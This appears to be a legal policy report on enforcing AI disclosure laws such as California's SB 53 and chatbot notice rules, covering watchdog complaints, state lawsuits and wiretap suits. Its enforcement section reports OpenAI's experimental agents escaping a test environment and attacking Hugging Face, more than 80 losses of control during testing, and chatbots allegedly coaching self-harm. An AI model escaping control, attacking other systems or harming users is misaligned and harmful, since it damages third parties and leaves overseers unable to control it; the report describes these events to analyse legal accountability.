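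Safety frameworks fall between the two. A developer writes its own framework, so the state does not dictate the message, and publishing it resembles publishing an existing moderation policy. But summarizing catastrophic risks requires the developer to give an opinion on a disputed subject. A judge might also doubt that an assessment of a model used only inside the company counts as commercial speech, since no customer is deciding whether to buy the model. California's best reply is probably that it asks developers to report their own conclusions, whatever those are, and not to judge anyone's political speech.

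A requirement to file incident reports should be easier to defend, because the reports describe events and go to a government office. Confidentiality alone won't protect the requirement, since the court treated the children's risk assessments as compelled speech even though they were also confidential.

Private suits could make even a simple notice requirement harder to defend against a free-speech challenge. Suppose an operator tells users they are talking to "an automated assistant", and anyone can sue because this doesn't clearly say "AI". If such suits became common, operators would copy the state's wording to avoid them. A company could then argue, as CalChamber did, that the threat of litigation had taken away its choice of words. SB 243 reduces this risk by letting only injured people sue. A legislature could reduce it further by accepting any wording that an ordinary user would understand.

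A legislature could limit private suits against frontier developers to things a judge can check, such as whether the developer has a framework or ran the tests it promised. If plaintiffs could also sue because they thought a risk assessment was too optimistic, developers might feel pressed to publish opinions they don't hold, and a court might strike down the entire duty to publish the assessment.

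## How AI disclosure duties have been enforced so far

California's SB 53 was the only one of the three state frontier AI laws in force during 2026, so its first year is the only record of how officials enforce a duty to publish and follow a safety framework. That year, a watchdog group twice accused OpenAI of violating SB 53, OpenAI's models attacked another company, and California's attorney general sued OpenAI under much older laws. Private plaintiffs also sued AI companies, but mostly over other issues.

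### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity risk in the company's safety framework. At that level the framework requires safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

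OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said that a model needs the extra safeguards only if it combines high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

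To prove a violation, the state would have to establish what the framework means and what the model can do. Anyone can argue the meaning from published documents, but most of the evidence that would settle what the model can do is inside OpenAI. The company says it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

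The ambiguity helps the developer that wrote the framework. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but SB 53 has no such rule for frameworks, so a developer can make a loose promise and later choose the interpretation that suits it. It can also rewrite the promise, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little.

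The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No fine or lawsuit over GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have followed. The office may have investigated and accepted OpenAI's reading, or it may never have investigated. Outsiders can't tell which, and the Midas Project has no right to an answer.

In September, the Midas Project made a second allegation, this time about OpenAI's Astra models. It said OpenAI hadn't published the risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for "loss of control" dangers (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This claim should be much easier to check, because a company has either published a document or not. It is also more serious than a missing release date, because readers would learn from the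 assessment whether the company thinks it can control the model.

Both allegations depended on OpenAI's published framework, without which nobody outside the company could have compared its conduct with its promises. The Midas Project took only days to find the first discrepancy, so a lack of people looking for violations doesn't explain why no public ruling followed.

### The attack on Hugging Face

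In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI says it learned of the escape only days later, from Hugging Face. OpenAI announced the incident on July 21.

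California said the incident didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). This is probably because the attack physically hurt nobody and began in a test, both of which matter under the law's definition of a critical incident.

OpenAI later admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If none of those episodes injured anyone, the company may not have had to report any of them to the state. A private right of action would not have helped, because a plaintiff can't enforce a duty that the legislature didn't impose. A shorter deadline would not have helped either, because OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening.

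Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, first proposed a broader bill, SB 1047. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, a decision Wiener now calls a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

### What California's lawsuit relies on

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the attack and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September. His office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) also mentions that the office was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. On November 16, about four months after the attack, Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco.

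The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and the law on *public nuisance*, but not SB 53. Public nuisance law covers conduct that endangers a whole community, such as blocking a road or polluting the air. Bonta argues that untested safeguards around dangerous models put anyone with an internet connection at risk.

One accusation still closely resembles a breach of the framework duty in SB 53, which forbids frontier developers from ignoring their published frameworks or making misleading statements about following them. Bonta alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" while assuring customers and the public that it tested models in secure, constantly monitored environments. In the complaint's introduction, he presents this kind of conduct as deceptive and dangerous under general law.

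Prosecutors have good reasons to prefer the older laws. SB 53's penalty section caps fines at $1 million per violation and doesn't mention court orders. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the attorney general can ask a judge to change how a company operates and to impose up to $2,500 for each violation. Judges may count violations by the number of people a company misled, so the total can be large. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, based on roughly 242,000 violations at $1,250 each. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices he calls risky (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

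Bonta devotes much of the complaint's introduction to alleging that OpenAI "thwarted" the investigation by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. He says the company answered his subpoenas with public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. He argues that this is why the full extent of its violations is unknown.

OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack and had worked constructively with Bonta's office. He also said the suit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major laboratory has found. No court has yet ruled on the dispute.

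The dispute suggests that private lawyers would struggle to uncover hidden violations. An attorney general can demand documents before suing, but a private plaintiff usually has to file a complaint that survives a motion to dismiss before a judge will order the company to hand over documents. If OpenAI did give a state prosecutor mostly blog posts, it would hardly have given more to a nonprofit that asked. The subpoenas did produce some information, though, since the figure of more than 80 losses of control came from OpenAI's dealings with Bonta's office.

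The case also gives a rough idea of how many staff public enforcement takes. The complaint lists eight lawyers under Bonta's name, five deputies and their three supervisors. A state office can assign a team that size to an attack that made headlines around the world, but it seems less likely to do so for an ambiguous sentence in a safety framework.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how California carries out SB 53 will affect AI governance well beyond the state. So far, California has vigorously enforced its general laws after a visible failure, but it has brought no known case to enforce the disclosure duties themselves.

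### Suits by other states

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack. He alleged that the company had released ChatGPT without knowing whether it was safe (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). At least eight other states have sued over harm to users. They allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, fed paranoia and coached people to hurt themselves or others. In December 2025, dozens of attorneys general had written to leading AI companies demanding better safeguards against such harms.

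These cases rest on general consumer protection or nuisance law, not an AI disclosure statute, but they may have more effect than a disclosure case would. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), a post on Bot Mutiny, an anonymous site that tracks AI incidents, cites a Reuters report that OpenAI paused training its most capable models after the filing and said it would not resume until it had added safeguards. The filing may not have caused the pause, since OpenAI was also dealing with the attack and several investigations.

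### Borrowing another law's violation

Like Bonta, private plaintiffs in California can use the Unfair Competition Law to sue over a violation of another statute, which lawyers call "borrowing" that statute. But private plaintiffs can't collect the Unfair Competition Law's civil penalties.

Borrowing can work even after a legislature has repealed the right to sue under the borrowed law. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), customers accused the bank of not giving the fee notices required by a federal law on savings accounts. Congress had repealed customers' right to sue over such violations, but the California Supreme Court let the case proceed because the customers were enforcing the ban on unlawful business practices in California's Unfair Competition Law, not the federal law itself. Under *Cel-Tech* (1999), however, a plaintiff can't use the Unfair Competition Law if another statute actually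 bars the suit or clearly permits the conduct.

AB 2013, the training-data law, is well suited to private enforcement because it doesn't bar private suits. A developer that posted no summary of its training data would be engaged in an unlawful practice, much as a bank would be if it sent no fee notice.

SB 53 is harder for private plaintiffs to enforce because its penalty clause names only the attorney general. *Rose* helps a plaintiff who seeks an injunction rather than the penalty, but no court appears to have ruled on whether a private plaintiff can get one for a violation of SB 53.

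Bonta can borrow in the same way, so SB 53 could still play a part in the state's case against OpenAI, although the complaint's caption and opening paragraphs don't mention it.

Private plaintiffs must have lost money or property, which blocks most individuals, but organizations can meet this requirement more easily. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that a doctors' group had lost money or property because it had spent staff time helping members deal with an insurer's policy on referrals. To qualify this way, a group must have had its mission before the dispute, the practice must threaten that mission, and the spending can't be preparation for the lawsuit.

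A watchdog group could try the same argument if it pulled staff off other projects to work out the information a missing risk assessment would have contained. The developer would reply that monitoring AI companies is the group's ordinary work and required no extra resources.

A subscriber has a narrower route to enforcing AB 2013, because she would have to show that she would have looked at the training-data summary and then paid less or chosen another service. California's July 2026 brief defending the law against xAI gives her some help. The brief relies on the public's interest in this information, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. But a judge might doubt that many people choose a chatbot by reading about its training data.

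### Nonprofits against five AI companies

Four days before California sued OpenAI, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business under the Unfair Competition Law. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying any more models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI as the other plaintiffs. The nonprofits' lawyers include Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey.

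The groups allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with the use of property, including computers. This allegation closely follows California's definition of a nuisance. The groups also allege that advances in AI forced them to redirect resources from planned work, according to Australasian Lawyer's *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies* (2026). This second allegation appears intended to meet the *Aetna* test.

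Bot Mutiny lists five practices that the groups call unlawful, including building AI that improves itself and deploying systems that hack other people's computers or can escape their developers' control. None of the five is a failure to disclose. This makes sense because an order to publish another document would do little for plaintiffs who believe the technology could kill everyone.

The title of Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* suggests that lawyers were already skeptical of such cases in September. The groups are asking one trial judge to halt an industry because of a future risk that experts dispute. The judge could find that the groups have standing and still rule that a decision this large belongs to the legislature.

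Disclosure matters in the case mainly as evidence. The complaint quotes Altman, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and other executives on the chance of disaster. It also cites Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, which warned that the insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Securities law requires companies to describe their risks to investors, so a disclosure duty produced evidence for a private suit that is not about enforcing that duty. But a company whose candid statements are quoted in a complaint may ask its lawyers to make later ones vaguer.

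### Suits by customers and families

Customers who paid for an AI product can sue more easily. In November 2026 a federal magistrate judge let part of a proposed class action against Anthropic continue. The customers claim that the company misled them about how much they could use its chatbot, Claude, on its most expensive plans. The judge found the advertising "plausibly misleading", according to Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates*. This ordinary false-advertising case has gone further than any known private suit over a safety framework because the plaintiffs say they got less than they paid for.

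Families of people who were harmed have also sued under the Unfair Competition Law, alongside other claims. The parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. Besides negligence and product liability, they alleged that OpenAI's business practices were unlawful because they violated California's laws against assisting a suicide and practicing psychology without a license. They could not base this claim on SB 243, which did not take effect until January 2026.

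Later plaintiffs can add an SB 243 claim, but in a case about a child's death, the minimum of $1,000 per violation adds little to the other damages, and the family's lawyers would take the case without it. The chatbot law may be more useful as a standard of care, because a company with no protocol for suicidal users would find it hard to argue that it was careful. Washington and Oregon passed their own chatbot laws in 2026, but they don't take effect until January 2027.

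### Wiretap suits over chatbots

The closest thing to mass litigation over AI disclosure relies on California's Invasion of Privacy Act of 1967. The act forbids reading a private communication in transit without the consent of everyone taking part, or helping someone else to do so. A plaintiff can collect $5,000 per violation or three times her actual loss, whichever is greater, even if she lost nothing.

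Suppose a shoe shop's website has a chat window that runs on software rented from another company, whose servers receive each message as the customer types it. The shop can't eavesdrop on its own conversation, but the customer can claim that the software company eavesdropped and that the shop helped. If the shop had told her about the software company before she began, and she had carried on, it could argue that she consented, so in practice the lawsuit is about a missing notice. A shop that had 2,000 of these chats in a year without giving notice could face a claim for $10 million.

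The main dispute is whether the vendor is an outsider. In *Graham v. Noom* (2021), a federal judge compared the vendor's software to a tape recorder that the website's owner uses to record its own conversations, which would be legal. In *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2023), another judge in the same district reasoned that a vendor is an outsider if it is capable of using the messages for its own purposes, whether or not it does.

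The split has made outcomes hard to predict. Arisha Byars sued both Goodyear and Hot Topic, a clothing chain, over their website chats. In February 2023, a federal judge in the district that includes Los Angeles let the Goodyear case continue. Eleven days later, another judge in that district, Jesus Bernal, who later heard xAI's challenge to AB 2013, dismissed the Hot Topic case. He criticized the plaintiff's lawyers for filing many nearly identical complaints. A company that receives one of these complaints can't know which view its judge will take, and that uncertainty raises the price of a settlement.

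Newer cases involve AI directly. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), callers to companies including Verizon and Hulu alleged that a Google AI system was listening to their calls and suggesting answers to the staff. Google pointed out that its terms stopped it from using the calls to train its models without its business customers' permission. The judge let the case continue because Google could still use the data with that permission. In *Taylor v. ConverseNow* (2025), a woman who called Domino's to order a pizza gave her name, address and card details to an AI assistant run by another company. She alleged that nobody had told her this, and her case also survived a motion to dismiss.

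Plaintiffs have done less well when they have had to produce evidence. In July 2025 the Ninth Circuit ruled for the shoe company Converse because the customer could not show that the vendor running its website chat had read her messages in transit. One of the judges would have held that the 1967 act doesn't cover internet messages at all. In October, in a related case about tracking software, Judge Vince Chhabria called the act "a total mess" and urged the legislature to rewrite it. The state Senate had voted unanimously in June for a bill to exempt ordinary commercial uses, but the bill stalled in the Assembly.

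The chatbot cases are hard to count because many claims end after a demand letter, others go to arbitration, and most recent suits under the act concern tracking software instead of chat. But plaintiffs have a stronger incentive to bring a wiretap claim than to sue under the newer AI laws. The wiretap claim offers five times SB 243's minimum damages, requires no proof of loss, and can be brought against any business that rents its chat software.

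Companies can usually reduce their exposure by placing a one-sentence notice above the chat box, though customers may read it as rarely as they read Proposition 65 signs. A contract that stops the vendor from keeping or reusing the messages would be more useful. The *Noom* approach encourages such contracts because it does not treat a vendor that only stores messages for the company as an eavesdropper. Under the *Javier* approach, a contractual promise may not be enough, as Google found, so companies have less reason to negotiate one and more reason to rely on a notice instead.

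## AI duties tested one by one

AI duties differ so much that a right to sue that works for one may be useless or harmful for another. A shop can avoid most wiretap claims over its chatbot by adding one sentence above the chat box, while a frontier developer that has ignored its safety framework may have to delay a model or build new safeguards. The table compares each kind of duty on the same questions. The framework duty has two rows because publishing a framework is much easier to check than following it.

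| Duty | Can an outsider see a breach? | Is the standard definite? | Does a cure lower the risk? | Defendants | Closest comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Yes | Mostly, since the law lists the topics | Slightly | About a dozen, mostly rich | Unfiled chemical reports |
| Follow the framework | Rarely | Only if the developer wrote it that way | Yes, sometimes greatly | About a dozen, mostly rich | Fraud that insiders expose |
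| Report critical incidents | Rarely | The deadline is, the definition less so | Only if the report arrives in time | Frontier developers of any size | Unfiled chemical reports, but harder to spot |
| Describe models and training data | Yes if the description is missing, rarely if it is false | Yes for launch reports, no for training data | Hardly | Few for launch reports, many for training data | Website suits if missing, insider fraud cases if false |
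| Tell users about AI and label AI content | Usually for notices, less often for labels | Depends on the state | Little in a shop, more for companion chatbots and deepfakes | Thousands, many of them small | Website suits |
| Keep chatbot safety protocols | Partly, by sending test messages | Partly | Yes | Chatbot companies of every size | Water pollution suits |

### The harder answers

A chatbot notice is a definite duty in some states but not in others. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) explains that California and Oregon require a notice only if a reasonable person would take the chatbot for a human. Washington's law requires one at the start of every companion chatbot conversation and at least every three hours after that, so a tester could check compliance with a script. In California and Oregon, the two sides can argue about what a reasonable person would have believed, and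 the cost of that argument encourages them to settle.

Content labels are harder to check than notices. An outsider can test an image generator by making a picture and looking for the required mark. But an unlabeled picture on somebody's website breaks the rule only if AI made it, and an outsider may be unable to prove that it did. A law firm that relied on detection software would sue some people over real photographs.

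An outsider can see that a training data summary is missing but has little chance of showing that one is false. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model can memorize a document without reproducing it, so failing to extract a book from a model doesn't prove that the developer didn't train on it. Questioning a model also can't reveal whether people consented to the use of their data. Shen and colleagues expect that data workers, data vendors or consumers who know that a summary is wrong may have to push for these claims to be checked.

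Data transparency laws can fall short in three ways. The required disclosure may not serve the law's purpose, no one may be checking that it is accurate, and it may not change what companies do. A private suit can help with the second problem but does little about the other two. Suppose a photographer wants to know whether a developer trained on her pictures. If she wins an order under AB 2013, she gets a high-level summary stating that the data include copyrighted images, but not whether hers are among them.

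Chatbot safety protocols do better on the test. A tester can type a message about suicide and see whether the chatbot offers a crisis line, and fixing a failure could save a life. Oregon and Washington will also require operators to publish how many crisis referrals they made in a year. These counts are the closest thing in AI law to a factory's discharge report, but they are hard to interpret. A high count could mean that the chatbot detects distress well or that it attracts many distressed users. A count of zero from an app with a million users would be more informative, and would give a lawyer or a state official good reason to start testing.

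### Thousands of small businesses or a dozen rich ones

Notice and labeling requirements already apply to many businesses, and more are likely to follow. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. Some labeling proposals extend to ordinary households. National Law Review describes a New Jersey bill that would require home sellers to disclose AI editing of their listing photos, with penalties of $500 for the first violation and up to $1,000 for each later one.

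There are far fewer frontier developers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with published policies, and some of those, such as the start-up Magic, may be too small for the heaviest state duties to apply. A law firm that sends hundreds of template notices a year would quickly run out of frontier developers to send them to.

Most of these companies can also afford to fight for years, as ExxonMobil did. They have a strong reason to, because a developer that concedes what a sentence in its framework means may be held to that reading when it releases its next model. A developer might still pay $20,000 to end a dispute over a release date, but a dozen defendants are too few to support a business built on such settlements. The greater danger with frontier duties is that no one will sue, because outsiders can't see the violation.

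### A pet shop without a notice

Suppose a pet shop in Tacoma, Washington, rents a chatbot to answer questions about orders. The chatbot remembers each customer's animals, asks about them by name and offers condolences when one dies. Nothing on the page tells customers they are talking to software, and one customer sues.

California and Oregon exempt chatbots that only do customer service. Washington's narrower exemption doesn't cover a customer-service bot that sustains a relationship over several conversations and produces replies likely to stir the user's emotions. *A view from DC*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that a company trying to build brand loyalty with a chatbot may easily become subject to regulation. The pet shop's chatbot probably falls outside Washington's exemption for this reason.

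The customer would still struggle to win. Washington's law sets no statutory damages, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026). It relies on the state's consumer protection act, which requires an injury to business or property, and he would struggle to show one because he bought dog food he wanted at the advertised price. Oregon's law allows $1,000 per violation and doesn't define "violation", but its customer-service exemption would rule out his claim.

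A user who sues would do much better under the model law in *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), written for the Consumer Federation of America, EPIC and the children's advocacy group Fairplay. It covers nearly anything that simulates conversation, including customer-service bots. A chatbot must identify itself before its first reply, every hour after that, and whenever a user asks. The model law declares that a breach is an injury in fact, and gives a winning user $5,000 in total for all notice violations, or actual damages if they are higher, plus lawyers' fees.

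Suppose the shop would spend $15,000 on its defense and the customer's legal fees would be $20,000. The notice was undisputedly missing, so the customer has a 90% chance of winning $5,000 in damages plus those fees. The shop's expected loss at trial is $15,000 + 0.9 × ($5,000 + $20,000) = $37,500. It would be better off settling for $10,000, and it could add the notice the same afternoon for free. If a judge certified a class of 300 customers, the damages alone could reach $1.5 million. The safety gain would be close to zero, since few of those customers relied on the chatbot for anything more important than a delivery date.

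The model law would give the shop some protection. The attorney general must publish a template notice, so a business that copies it should know it has complied. The $5,000 total also stops a customer from multiplying his claim by chatting more often. But the model law has no cure period and no exemption for small businesses.

The company that supplied the chatbot is a better defendant than the shop that uses it. A supplier that serves 4,000 shops could switch on a notice for all of them with one default setting, and it is more likely to have a lawyer. The model law applies to anyone who creates, distributes or makes available a chatbot, so the customer can sue either the shop or the supplier. A lawyer paid by the case would rather sue 4,000 shops that settle than one supplier that fights. A legislature could prevent such mass suits against shops by making the supplier responsible for the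 notice unless a shop has removed it.

### A permit that the polluter writes

A Clean Water Act plaintiff compares the discharge a plant measured with the limit regulators set. A frontier developer sets its own limits in its safety framework, usually in words rather than numbers, and nobody publishes the measurements. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that laboratories also decide what their safety policies cover and revise them unilaterally. A developer could therefore promise to keep a risk at an "acceptable" level and change the promise after failing to meet it.

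Illinois's yearly audits might supply some of the missing measurements. The law firm Cooley explains that an independent auditor must decide whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, which requires developers to follow their own frameworks. The auditor must also identify any material deviations from the law's requirements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the report to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

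A published finding that a developer had skipped a promised test would make a lawsuit far cheaper to bring. Illinois bars private suits over the act, but a developer that publishes one framework for several states could be sued in another state. Cooley warns clients that audit findings may become evidence in litigation and that reports may serve as "roadmaps for regulators".

The audits will still be a poor substitute for discharge reports. Many factories report monthly, but the audits will be annual, and a developer may have replaced the model by the time one takes place. The developer hires the auditor and can redact the public copy. An auditor gives a professional opinion, which is easier to dispute than a zinc reading. The act requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards, but *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that no standardized external audits of these frameworks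 existed.

Illinois could make the audits more useful by requiring each report to include a few facts that the developer may not redact. The report could list each test promised in the framework, the date the developer ran it and whether the result crossed a threshold. It could also give the number of times the developer lost control of a model during testing. Outsiders could then notice a missing test without having to trust the auditor's overall opinion.

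The state already receives some information more often. Large developers must send the Illinois agency summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments for internal use, normally every three months. These summaries are less useful than measurements because they report the company's own judgment, but their schedule is closer to that of a pollution report.

### The Midas allegation as a citizen suit

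SB 53 doesn't let the Midas Project sue over its claim that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without required safeguards. Suppose California had added a citizen-suit clause copied from the Clean Water Act, which required 60 days' notice before suing and allowed an injunction, penalties paid to the state, and legal fees for a winning plaintiff.

A plaintiff could easily write the notice from published documents, but it would give OpenAI 60 days to respond. The easiest response would be to rewrite the framework, which SB 53 allows. A court that followed *Gwaltney* might then treat the violation as wholly past. To prevent this, the clause would have to require courts to judge each release by the framework in force that day and to accept only a change in safeguards as a cure.

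Standing would depend on the legislature. California's courts don't have to follow the federal standing rules, so a statute could let any resident sue. If the statute required "injury in fact", as SB 243 does, the suit would probably fail for lack of standing, because a missing safeguard hurts nobody in particular until something goes wrong.

The case would probably survive a motion to dismiss on the published record. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card, the safety report published with the model, describes the release as the first OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity. The Midas Project could then demand the results of OpenAI's autonomy tests, the records of its Safety Advisory Group and any evidence that the safeguards existed. OpenAI would object that these files reveal trade secrets and security weaknesses. A judge could restrict access to lawyers and experts, but the dispute could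 easily take months.

At trial, the Midas Project would have to show that the framework required the safeguards. If the judge accepted OpenAI's narrower reading, the outcome would depend on whether GPT-5.3-Codex had *long-range autonomy*, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists long-range autonomy among the capabilities for which it is still developing advanced evaluations. If neither side could measure the ability, the side with the burden of proof would lose. The Midas Project would ordinarily have that burden, but under a rule like Proposition 65's, OpenAI would have to prove that its model lacked the ability.

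The group couldn't rely on the Hugging Face attack in July, because it involved later models. A second notice over those models would have been much stronger, because they worked on their own for days. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models ...* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several experts thought the models had reached the "Critical" level, at which OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" until it specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI would still have had a possible defense, because one definition of Critical refers to previously unknown security flaws "of all severity levels", and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project acknowledged that the flaws in the attack might not qualify.

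Winning a lawsuit over GPT-5.3-Codex would bring the state a penalty of at most $1 million and produce an order that OpenAI follow its *Preparedness Framework*. The judge would have trouble specifying what OpenAI must build, because the framework describes "the kinds of safeguards we expect to need". OpenAI would also have released several newer models by then. The most useful order would probably require an outside evaluation of autonomy before the next release, with published results. A donor-funded group might consider that result worth two years of work, but a lawyer paid by the hour would take easier cases.

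### What companies publish when strangers can sue

Such a suit could also make the next framework less informative. A company that fears private suits can publish less, make its promises vaguer or move them into a document that the law doesn't cover.

Shareholder suits over misleading statements offer the longest record of how companies react to litigation. Goldberg and Hansen, in *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation*, credit a 1995 federal reform with curbing abusive suits by requiring plaintiffs to identify the misleading statement and show an actual loss. The reform also protected forecasts that came with meaningful warnings. Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson found in 2001 that technology companies issued more forecasts after it passed. In 2009 Jonathan Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk found that companies gave investors less information after shareholders sued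 them over their disclosures.

Fear of lawsuits can also prompt companies to disclose information. Douglas Skinner argued in 1994 that managers announce bad earnings news early partly because hiding it would invite a larger suit later. A frontier AI developer might likewise report a dangerous test result sooner if it expected a court to punish the delay.

Courts have given companies a good reason to word their commitments vaguely. In *Retail Wholesale v. Hewlett-Packard* (2017), shareholders sued after the company's chief executive resigned for breaking its published ethics code. The Ninth Circuit ruled for the company, reasoning that such a code is inherently aspirational. To seek the same protection, an AI developer's lawyers could replace "we will pause" with "we aim to manage risk appropriately".

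AI developers are less free to stay silent than companies making voluntary forecasts, because the state laws list topics that a framework must cover. Developers are most likely to withhold information they now volunteer. For example, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex reached the High threshold and applied the rating as a precaution. If that rating lets strangers sue over missing safeguards, a developer unsure which rating applies has a reason to choose the lower one.

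Developers have already separated some of their promises from their legal duties. When SB 53 took effect, Anthropic made a new Frontier Compliance Framework its document for complying with the law and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a "voluntary safety policy". On May 28, 2026, OpenAI similarly made its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which aims to meet "baseline legal requirements", its framework under SB 53 and kept the Preparedness Framework as a separate document. In February, Nolan described the commitments in the Preparedness Framework as legally binding, but in July described the document as voluntary.

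The legal document makes some definite statements. Its top cybersecurity tier repeats much of the definition of Critical, and OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels. But the company uses "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold and tailors its safeguards "as appropriate", and the section on safeguards doesn't repeat the promise to halt development. A plaintiff suing under SB 53 would have much less to rely on than the Midas Project had in February.

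The companies have an innocent explanation for keeping two documents. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law, and a company is more likely to keep ambitious promises if breaking one doesn't automatically bring a fine. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI makes a related argument about Anthropic's 2026 revision of its voluntary policy. It prefers honesty about a company's constraints to promises the company won't keep, but worries that other developers will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Voluntary promises still have some legal force, because an attorney general can sue over a misleading one under general consumer law.

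Developers were weakening their frameworks anyway. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) followed 710 commitments through successive versions of these frameworks and found that 75% of the changes it traced weakened or removed a commitment. Developers' own accounts did not clearly identify 64% of the important changes, and did not mention 30% even in general terms. Developers left 70% of weakened commitments unannounced, compared with 52% of strengthened ones. The exact percentages deserve some caution because an AI system did the first round of coding and only Zhu checked it by hand. The study also doesn't test whether fear of liability caused any of the changes.

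SB 53 requires a developer to justify a revision but not to list what it changed, so the law falls slightly short of Anthropic's statement that it ensures developers can't abandon their commitments "quietly". Anthropic's own compliance framework has a changelog covering four versions, but Zhu found that the company had withdrawn the first three, so readers can't check the changelog against them.

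Private lawsuits could help enforce a law requiring developers to list every changed commitment and keep old versions online. Anyone could find a breach by comparing two files, and fixing it would give readers information they need. To prevent trivial suits, the legislature would only have to exclude corrections of spelling and layout.

### The argument over private suits

In a 2025 paper for the Progressive Policy Institute, a center-left think tank, Goldberg and Hansen argue that only people who have suffered harm should be able to bring private suits over AI. They say that deciding whom to punish for an AI error takes a prosecutor's judgment, because the developer, the business that deployed the model or the user may be at fault. A public investigator can look into who is at fault before filing, while a private lawyer paid per violation has little reason to. They also worry that a cheap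 class settlement could wipe out the claims of the few members who were harmed.

A study by the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, found that people in Illinois biometric class actions received $506 on average while the lawyers received $11.5 million. This comparison overstates the imbalance because it sets one person's payment against the fees for representing an entire class. It is more useful to ask whether employers handled fingerprints more safely after the lawsuits, and the evidence from Illinois that they did is weak.

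Their best evidence for public enforcement comes from California's privacy law. In 2021, Attorney General Bonta said that 75% of the companies that received a notice to cure had complied. Consumer groups can reply that this figure covers only companies the state had already caught, and not those that ignored the law because they expected nobody to look.

EPIC and its allies argue that chatbot companies have repeatedly put profit ahead of their users' safety and should not be left to regulate themselves. A missing notice may slightly harm many people, none of whom can prove a loss large enough to interest a lawyer. A fixed sum solves that problem. Goldberg and Hansen's best reply is that a missing notice is not an injury just because it is called one. Federal courts would probably reject many of these claims after *TransUnion*, and in state courts the fixed sum would attract the same lawyers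 who now sue over websites.

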